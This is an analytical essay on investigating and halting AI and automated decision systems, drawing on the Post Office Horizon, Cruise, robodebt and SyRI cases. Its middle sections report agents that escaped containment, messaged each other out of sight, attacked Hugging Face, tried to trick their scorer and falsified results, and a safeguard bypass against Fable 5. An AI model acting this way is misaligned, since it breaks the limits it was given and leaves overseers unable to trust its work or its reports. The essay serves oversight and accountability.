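Defenders of language models can reply that loan officers are no better at reporting why they made a decision. An officer may sincerely give income as the reason when the spelling in the application actually put her off, and no log records her thoughts. The law has never required officials to understand their own psychology before they refuse an application.

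A model is easier to test than a human officer because it starts afresh each time. An officer shown the same file 200 times, with and without spelling mistakes, would remember it. But an officer handles perhaps 20 files a day, and her colleagues don't all share her prejudices, while a hidden preference in the model can affect all 100,000 decisions a year. An officer can also be questioned under oath and punished for lying, whereas a model's answer to a later question is only more text. Human fallibility is a good argument against demanding perfect explanations from machines, but it doesn't excuse an operator who fails to keep what an investigator would need to rerun the decisions.

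The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem. She argues that for consequential decisions organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead use models that people can read directly, such as short scoring formulas and lists of rules. She says these are often about as accurate as opaque models on tables of meaningful data.

The checks that are difficult with the language model are easy with such a formula. The replay and the causal test each take a single sum. Several factors can each be decisive, as with the applicant's 612, but everyone can see the whole list.

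The strongest objection is that some opaque models are more accurate. Suppose a lender's readable formula makes 1,500 wrong decisions a year and a language model makes 1,000. By choosing the formula, the lender would wrong 500 more people in order to be able to explain its decisions. The formula might still be the better choice if applicants can find and reverse most of its mistakes, because a mistake that nobody can find stays uncorrected. Anyone who defends the opaque model as more accurate should have to show the difference on the lender's own applications.

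A formula also can't read a tenancy agreement. The lender could have a language model extract the facts, such as three years at the address, and leave the decision to the formula. The model may still misread a date, but the applicant can check the date against her own papers, which she can't do with a decision given without reasons. This approach suits loans, benefits and other decisions that depend on a limited number of facts. It doesn't suit an agent that writes emails or repairs software, because nobody can write a short formula for that work, so investigators will have to make do with records and reruns.

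## Can outsiders rely on evidence the operator holds?

The organisation under investigation, or one of its suppliers, usually holds the records and controls the reruns that investigators need. A lender that rents its language model may therefore be unable to explain why it refused a loan, even if it wants to. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, considers this common in the EU, where the law often requires one organisation to explain a decision while others hold the evidence. An applicant who wins a court order against the lender may get everything the lender has and still not learn which version of the model was used.

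An outsider also has to ask whether the events in a record happened and whether the record includes every event. Zhao takes these questions from the standards for financial audits, which call the first occurrence and the second completeness. Suppose the lender queries a credit agency once for each application and gives an auditor a file of 100,000 decisions. If the agency billed the lender for 100,400 queries, about 400 applications are missing from the file. The auditor should also look for decisions without a query, because the lender can't have checked those applicants' payments. The comparison works because the agency keeps its own count and gains nothing by hiding the lender's refusals.

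### The Post Office and Horizon

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local post office branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. The main evidence was usually a shortfall reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, and in those cases it was the supposed victim, investigator and prosecutor.

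Horizon was conventional software. Its supplier, Fujitsu, kept a log of known errors and a detailed record of each branch's transactions. The Post Office could request the transaction records, but its contract limited the number of requests it could make each year without paying extra, and in many cases it made none. The sub-postmasters had only what their screens and printouts showed.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence otherwise. Sub-postmasters therefore had to point to a fault in a system they could not examine. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for data about Horizon's faults, but the court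 let the trial go ahead without much of it.

The presumption can mislead a court even when the software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 13,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software reports a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time, yet it reports about 16 false shortfalls a year. If 50 sub-postmasters a year really steal, 16 of the 66 shortfalls, or 24%, are false. A court sees only the shortfalls and not the roughly 156,000 accounts that balanced, so the software's general reliability is a poor guide to the case before it.

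A civil claim by 555 sub-postmasters exposed the faults. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log, but the claimants obtained it, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified for them. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024, by category, without anyone re-examining each branch's accounts.

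### A presumption against whoever withholds evidence

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if a defendant withholds evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective, which is roughly the opposite of what the English courts did. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses recommends far too much, and the patient ends up in hospital. His claim against the manufacturer would go as follows:

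1. He presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as his hospital notes and a screenshot of the dose.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can limit who sees trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an intelligible form.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.
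4. The patient must still prove his injury and its cause. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically follow from such a defect.
5. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence of its own.

A manufacturer might try to avoid disclosure by keeping no records. The directive partly prevents this, because the court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging the law requires. For high-risk AI, the logging duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, and a manufacturer can comply with them and still delete its logs as soon as the law allows. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient can also succeed by showing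 only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The directive also helps when several companies hold parts of the evidence. A claimant can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. If the app relies on a rented language model, the model's supplier may be a defendant too, and the court can then order it to disclose the evidence it holds.

None of this helps the refused loan applicant, because the directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in other claims for damages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant therefore depends on her rights under the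 GDPR and on whatever disclosure her national courts allow.

### An incomplete account from Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

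Cruise had the video and the car's data. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging by the time it met officials from several agencies the day after the crash, but nobody from the company mentioned it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had expected officials to understand it without an explanation. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

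Cruise already had a legal duty to report the crash because NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Cruise's first reports described the collision but left out the dragging. Such a report is incomplete even if every sentence in it is true, and an official with nothing else to compare it with has no reason to ask for more footage.

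The findings also depended on who investigated. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. These penalties were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars developing its taxis, and losing its permits cost it much more.

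### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Two companies held the evidence about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. Hugging Face could not tell from the log whose agents had carried out the intrusion, or whether the model behind them was a commercial one or one that anybody can download. It had first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack commands in it, so it used an openly published model on its own machines.

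OpenAI had the other half of the evidence, including the agents' instructions, their messages to each other and their written reasoning. On 20 July it connected its agents to the intrusion, and it announced this the next day. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it.

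OpenAI's first account (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that agents had gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the security alert of 19 July that led OpenAI to the cause. One of its teams had noticed instances of this in late May, as well as agents leaving messages for each other, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what these observations meant. While fixing that problem, the security team rebuilt a service the agents had been using, which erased their earlier messages before anyone realised they might be evidence.

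### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI raised the limit on how much they could process at each return visit, and supplied many more transcripts for the third:

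| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Processing limit (tokens per minute) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million | The visit originally planned |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | To find out how OpenAI had chosen the data, and run more tests |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | To fill gaps that the investigators had pointed out |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they provided little evidence about agents that exchanged messages but never joined the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the attack. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It estimates that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but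 that these transcripts included only slightly over 90% of the activity because many had gaps. This was a good test of completeness, although OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

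The investigators also revised the first account of the motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had been looking for solutions to the test they were taking. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Many of the agents already thought their task was impossible. OpenAI's August report also describes their preoccupation with the scorer, but still calls the search for solutions online a main reason for their behaviour, so the two organisations do not fully agree on the motive.

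### The limits of that investigation

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how much the agents had compromised, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not rerun its decisions.

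OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that did not depend on companies' invitations would not have faced that problem.

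The agents themselves had tampered with the evidence, falsifying results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, apparently intended to fool the scorer rather than people, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of its systems to delete messages, and METR could not fully rule out that they had done so.

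There was also far too much material for three people to read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It produced well over 1,000 pages. It once missed a large amount of data, and another time it did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

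These limits affect some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can safely rely on the report's account of 700 agents attacking another company, because OpenAI had no motive to invent it and Hugging Face's log independently shows an attack by a large swarm. The claim that nothing else comparable happened has much weaker support. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it had found no other activity as serious, but METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's statement.

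### What authorities can demand

METR saw what OpenAI agreed to show it. The AI Act gives public authorities powers to demand evidence:

| Provision | Who can ask | What the provider must supply | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21 | National authorities | Documents showing that a high-risk system complies, and any logs the provider controls | A reasoned request |
| Article 74(12) | National market surveillance authorities | Full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system, remotely where appropriate | The authority needs it for its work |
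| Article 74(13) | The same authorities | The system's source code | They need it to assess compliance, and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient |
| Article 91 | The European Commission | Documents and further information about a general-purpose model | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Article 92 | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints | Access to the model itself, including source code | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks |

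The European Commission's summaries, *Article 91* and *Article 92*, add that its AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The source code of a learned model reveals little about the model's decisions, so the data and access to the model will usually be more useful.

In the lender's case, the authority would normally be its financial supervisor, which already knows how to inspect a bank. But the high-risk rules do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so the supervisor cannot use the Act to check the lender's compliance with them before then. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems. If the lender's scoring system runs on another company's model, the evidence about one refusal may fall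 under two authorities. A national authority that cannot get what it needs about the model can ask the AI Office, which must pass on relevant information within 30 days.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

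Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, although Mätzler reports that their title was "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Act also allows fines for failing to answer a request under Article 91.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that the requests do not mean any company has broken the law. The Commission does not intend to rely only on what providers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build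 on others' models, which could help it work out what to ask for.

But the records that mattered most in the Hugging Face case may be out of its reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and about 95% of the agents were copies of such a model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. If a provider disputes that reading for a model it never released, the courts may have to decide.

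### Records held by someone else

A record outside the operator's control helps only if its keeper has no reason to protect the operator. Fujitsu, which held the error log, was a separate company from the Post Office, but it had a valuable contract and a reputation to defend. The sub-postmasters could not get the log simply by asking for it. If an independent body had held the log and opened it to the defence, the accused could have used it to challenge the presumption. Some would probably have been acquitted in the 2000s instead of waiting until 2021 or later to be cleared.

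Hugging Face had interests opposed to OpenAI's, so its log is good evidence against OpenAI. Such evidence exists only when an agent affects somebody else's computers. For activity inside OpenAI, the nearest substitute is a hash-chained log whose latest hash is sent to an outsider every day. Such a log would have shown whether anyone, including an agent, had later changed or deleted recorded messages, but it could not have restored the messages that the security team erased in July.

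### Duties to report

The Cruise case shows that a duty to report is weak if the company writes the summary and nobody else sees the data behind it. If the rules had required Cruise to send every agency the complete video with its first report, the DMV could have known about the dragging on 3 October. It might then have suspended the permits and taken the taxis off the road up to three weeks earlier.

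Which incidents trigger the duty also matters. The agents' internet access in May had not yet caused serious harm, so a duty limited to serious incidents might not have covered it. A duty to report any loss of containment would have covered it, provided the team that noticed the access recognised it as a loss of containment. An outside body could then have asked about the access more than six weeks before the attack, but it would also have received many reports of trivial faults. A METR proposal reported by The Decoder would deal with this by having companies log all such incidents and investigate only the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

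In the Horizon cases, requiring Fujitsu to disclose known errors to the defence would have mattered more than requiring it to tell the Post Office, which was bringing the prosecutions.

### Investigators chosen by someone else

In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, an independent firm of forensic accountants, to investigate complaints about Horizon. The firm reported faults and complained that the Post Office was withholding files, and the Post Office ended its contract in 2015. A court or a regulator could have kept the firm on and ordered the Post Office to hand over the files. The firm might then have established that Horizon was at fault before the High Court did in 2019.

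An outside authority would have changed the questions in the Hugging Face investigation more than the findings about the agents. It could have asked why the signs in May led to nothing, and whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. Those answers would have been more useful to Hugging Face, and to any other company that OpenAI's agents might reach, than a detailed account of how the agents organised themselves.

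Investigations by invitation do tend to be faster and get more cooperation. METR's team was at OpenAI's offices eight days after the company announced its involvement, whereas the Commission took about a month to send its first questions. Nine researchers spoke to METR's team in some depth, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps. A company under compulsion may answer only what the authority asks. But official control doesn't rule out cooperation, since Uber's engineers helped the NTSB with its inquiry into the Tempe crash. Article 92 would let the Commission appoint METR's researchers as its experts and set their questions itself, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol.

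## Should a halt wait for investigation or audit?

A public authority may need a month to send its first questions and years to reach a finding, while the system goes on making decisions. The lender's applicants would want it stopped as soon as anyone suspects a fault, but the lender would want proof first. Laws differ on whether suspicion is enough, and some also allow a halt simply because nobody can check the system.

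| When the halt comes | Rule | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| After a finding | Korea's AI Act, Article 40 | An investigation that shows a breach of the Act |
| After a finding | EU AI Act, Article 79 | An evaluation by the national authority that finds a breach |
| Before the inquiry | Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
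| Before the inquiry | Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | A serious incident |
| Before the inquiry | China's rules on human-like services, Article 24 | The provider's discovery of a major security threat |
| Before the inquiry | EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | A deployer's reason to think the system may present a risk |
| Because nobody can check the system | EU AI Act, Article 83 | Missing technical documentation that the provider still fails to supply |

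### Korea, Vietnam and China

Under Korea's AI Act, in force since January 2026, the Minister of Science and ICT can open an investigation on the basis of a complaint alone, but can order a company to stop a violation only if the investigation finds one. Perez points out that such an order requires the company to end the breach, not to stop a running system, although the company may have to withdraw the system to comply. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. Digital Today reports that the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Because the minister can't issue an order without an investigation, the grace period largely suspends the power to halt as well.

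Korea's older informatization act, by contrast, allows a halt before anyone has shown a breach. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. A refused loan would hardly meet that test, but an agent that controls medical equipment might. The act's weakness is that the minister can only recommend that companies build in the shutdown function, so an agency may ask for a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. The 2026 act funds research into how to implement the function.

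Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authority, while deployers and users must record the incident. When necessary, agencies can also require suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail in these duties. A reassessment is a form of audit, but the law does not require one before a suspended system returns to use. For systems already running in March 2026, the authority can also request a halt without any incident if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. That power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 months in finance, healthcare and education.

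China's rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. No other binding rule in Perez's survey links a halt to the preservation of evidence. The provider decides what counts as a major threat and which records are relevant. The authorities can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious.

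### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme shows the harm waiting can do. From 2015 the government compared the income that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient supplied no payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student might have drawn benefits for half the year without earning anything, then worked for the other half at A$2,000 a fortnight. She would have earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would have counted A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she had spent on benefits, and the government would have demanded money back.

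Finding the flaw did not require a long inquiry, because an average does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had raised doubts about the method's legality in 2014. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them. The government did not appeal, nobody published the decisions, and other people kept receiving demands. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017. It recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients but did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

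The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, began work in 2022 and reported in July 2023. It explained how ministers and officials had let the scheme start and continue, but nobody had needed that explanation to stop the scheme.

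The 2017 tribunal decisions were good grounds for a pause while somebody settled the legal question, and a pause then would have prevented more than two years of wrongful demands. Officials could fairly reply that a tribunal reverses some decisions of every large agency, and that an agency can't suspend a system over each one, but these decisions found fault with the method, which the government was applying to hundreds of thousands of people.

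### How likely must a fault be?

Suppose the lender suspects that its software is assigning missed payments to the wrong customers. If it is, the wrong refusals cost applicants €20,000 a day. Pausing the software costs €3,000 a day in overtime and delays, whether or not there is a fault. If p is the probability of the fault, leaving the software running costs p × 20,000 a day on average, so a pause is worthwhile when

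p × 20,000 > 3,000, or p > 0.15

This is far below the 50% that a civil court would require. A lender that pauses whenever it is 20% sure something is wrong will find nothing wrong four times out of five. It still does better than if it had waited, because waiting in the fifth case would do much more harm than the four unnecessary pauses.

The calculation assumes that nobody can reverse a wrong refusal. If the lender kept its inputs and scores, it could reopen the cases and compensate for perhaps three quarters of the loss. Waiting would then cost €5,000 a day if the fault is real, and the threshold for halting would rise to 60%. An operator with poor records should therefore halt sooner than one with good records, which can more safely wait for a finding.

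Some harm cannot be repaired, however good the records are. The royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving robodebt demands. Where such harm is possible, even a weak suspicion can justify a pause. A pause can also do irreversible harm, for example if people lose their homes because their benefit payments are late. If the pause did €15,000 of damage a day instead of €3,000, the threshold would be 75%.

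A long inquiry does not change the threshold if both costs grow at a steady daily rate, but often they don't. Suppose that stopping and restarting the software costs an extra €30,000:

| Inquiry | Cost of pausing | Harm if a faulty system keeps running | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | €45,000 | €100,000 | 45% |
| 60 days | €210,000 | €1,200,000 | 17.5% |
| 60 days, with the pause costing €12,000 a day after the first ten | €660,000 | €1,200,000 | 55% |

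If the answer will arrive within a week, the lender can reasonably wait for it unless the suspicion is strong. If the inquiry will take two months, pausing makes more sense, unless the pause becomes more expensive as applicants turn to other lenders. The lender can also pause now and reconsider when costs rise or evidence arrives, instead of committing to the full 60 days.

A quick check may also help the lender decide whether to pause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software is faulty, and an auditor can spend a day comparing missed payments with the banks' own data. Her check detects a real fault 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no fault. If she finds a problem, the probability of a fault rises to 50% and the lender should pause; otherwise, it falls to about 1%. Leaving the software on during her check costs €2,000 on average, which is less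 than the cost of pausing it for a day. If the initial probability were 20%, leaving it on would cost €4,000, which is more than the cost of a pause, so the lender should pause before she begins.

All this treats a euro lost by an applicant as equal to a euro lost by the lender. The lender's managers may give applicants' losses less weight, because the lender pays for most of the pause while applicants pay for the fault. Without the threat of fines or lawsuits, they might not pause however probable the fault was. Officials may be too quick to halt if the public blames them for disasters but not for needless halts. Either side can also adjust its estimate of p to get the answer it wants.

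### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that diverted risky requests to a weaker model, but researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised this on 11 June in a call with White House officials about another subject. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

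The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

Officials argued that the bypass gave users dangerous hacking abilities, but the letter to Anthropic instead cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo notes that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic. The company had added about 50 organisations to an agreed list of 111 that could use Mythos, and press reports say that one was a South Korean telecoms firm the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off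 a telecoms firm when the government asked.

The government's best argument is the size of the possible loss. Even a 1% chance that a model could help attackers disrupt banks around the world might justify a few weeks without it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argues that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Government bodies, outside testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says the government knew the release date and did not object. Anthropic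 accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Lawyers also questioned the directive's legal basis. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies generally don't export such models, because customers use them remotely, and the export rules do not control remote access.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

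Anthropic also reports that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it is specific enough that others who have the report can repeat the test. The government published no finding, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

Halting first and investigating afterwards was defensible if officials honestly believed that the danger was grave. It is harder to defend their failure to publish a reason or to say in advance what would end the halt. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many experts consider such safeguards impossible at present, and if they are right, making them a condition for lifting the halt turns it into a ban.

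Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed score could serve as the threshold for withdrawing a model in the next dispute. But the companies drafting the scale would have to withdraw their own models, so a regulator would need to check that they have not set the threshold too high.

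### When nobody can check the system

Some systems are too secret for any inquiry to confirm or dispel suspicions about them. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data on people's work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to flag addresses with a higher estimated risk of welfare fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt their behaviour, and it did not tell people that they had been flagged. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system.

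The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI law did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion into people's lives, partly because nobody outside could verify how the system worked. It reached this ruling without finding that SyRI had flagged anyone wrongly. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Without seeing the risk model, the court could not judge whether the government had dealt with the danger of discrimination.

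A calculation like the lender's would have given the wrong answer here. If the suspicion starts at 10% and nobody can gather evidence, it never reaches 15%, and the system keeps running. That would reward operators for keeping no records and disclosing nothing. The court avoided this by expecting the government to show that the intrusion was justified.

One objection to a ban on everything people cannot fully understand is that it would also rule out language models, and perhaps loan officers. A workable rule would instead require operators to let an independent person test the system, even if no one can explain every decision. An auditor can test a language model without being able to explain each step, whereas no one could check SyRI because the government chose to keep it secret. The SyRI judgment is a limited precedent for the lender, since it concerned a state's duties under the Convention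 and its use of a great deal of personal data.

Article 83 of the AI Act applies a similar idea to products. If the provider of a high-risk system has no technical documentation and does not correct this, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled, even if nobody has shown that it does harm. Perez also describes proposals for AI chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. The operator would then need approval to continue, so the regulator would not need grounds to intervene. The protection would depend on who renewed the authorisation and what evidence they required.

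### Preserving the evidence

Halting a system can destroy the evidence of what it did. A running agent's memory may hold its current plan, the messages it has just read and the tool calls that are waiting for a reply, and much of this can disappear when somebody shuts the program down. A hasty repair can do similar damage. If a programmer at the lender notices that the cut-off is 620 instead of 600 and overwrites it, it may be impossible to prove later which refusals the mistake caused. OpenAI lost some of its agents' messages this way before the Hugging Face intrusion.

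The operator can usually limit the loss of evidence by preventing further harm before shutting anything down. For an agent, staff first revoke its passwords so that it can't send, buy or delete anything else. They then copy its memory, its logs and the exact version of the model to storage the agent can't reach, before stopping the program. If people are in immediate danger, staff should stop the program at once and accept that some evidence will be lost.

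The AI Act restricts repairs after a serious incident with a high-risk system. The provider must report the incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate without delay, but the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

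The article requires a provider to inform the authority before changing the system, but not to wait for permission. The provider can give notice and make the change on the same day, and the article does not expressly require it to keep the old version. The duty binds only providers, so it would not stop a lender that bought its software from changing a cut-off the lender sets itself. It also does not prevent an immediate halt, because a system can be switched off without being altered.

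Article 26(5) requires a deployer to inform the provider of a serious incident before the authorities, which gives the provider a head start. Perez proposes that deployers inform both at the same time. The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would go further than Article 73(6) by requiring developers to preserve the model's parameters and operating data whenever the government orders a stop.

### Before the system returns

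The lender can halt the system when it sees a 20% chance of a fault, because a needless pause is fairly cheap. Restarting a system that is still faulty would again cost applicants €20,000 a day, so the lender needs better evidence to restart than to stop.

Suppose investigators find the fault and the programmers repair it in a hurry. If such repairs work seven times out of ten, there is a 30% chance that the fault remains. That is twice the original threshold, so the system should stay off. An auditor then tests the repaired version with a method that passes 95% of sound systems and 10% of faulty ones. If it passes, the chance that it is still faulty is

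0.30 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%, and the lender can restart.

The investigation cannot replace this test, because it examined the old version and its decisions. A repair can create new problems, as Fable 5's stricter filter did for programmers with harmless requests. The auditor should therefore test the repaired system on the old refusals and on a fresh sample of applications that the original fault never affected.

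Aviation regulators already treat halting and resuming as separate decisions. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 on preliminary evidence. The US regulator let it fly again only in November 2020, after reviewing new flight-control software and requiring new training for pilots.

AI law has no equivalent procedure, so Perez wants every emergency order to state the conditions for a system's return and who may certify that they are met. Anthropic and the government negotiated the conditions for its models while the models were already off. The Miami Herald reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested and approved the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Neither the Herald nor Anthropic says what test result would have kept the models offline.

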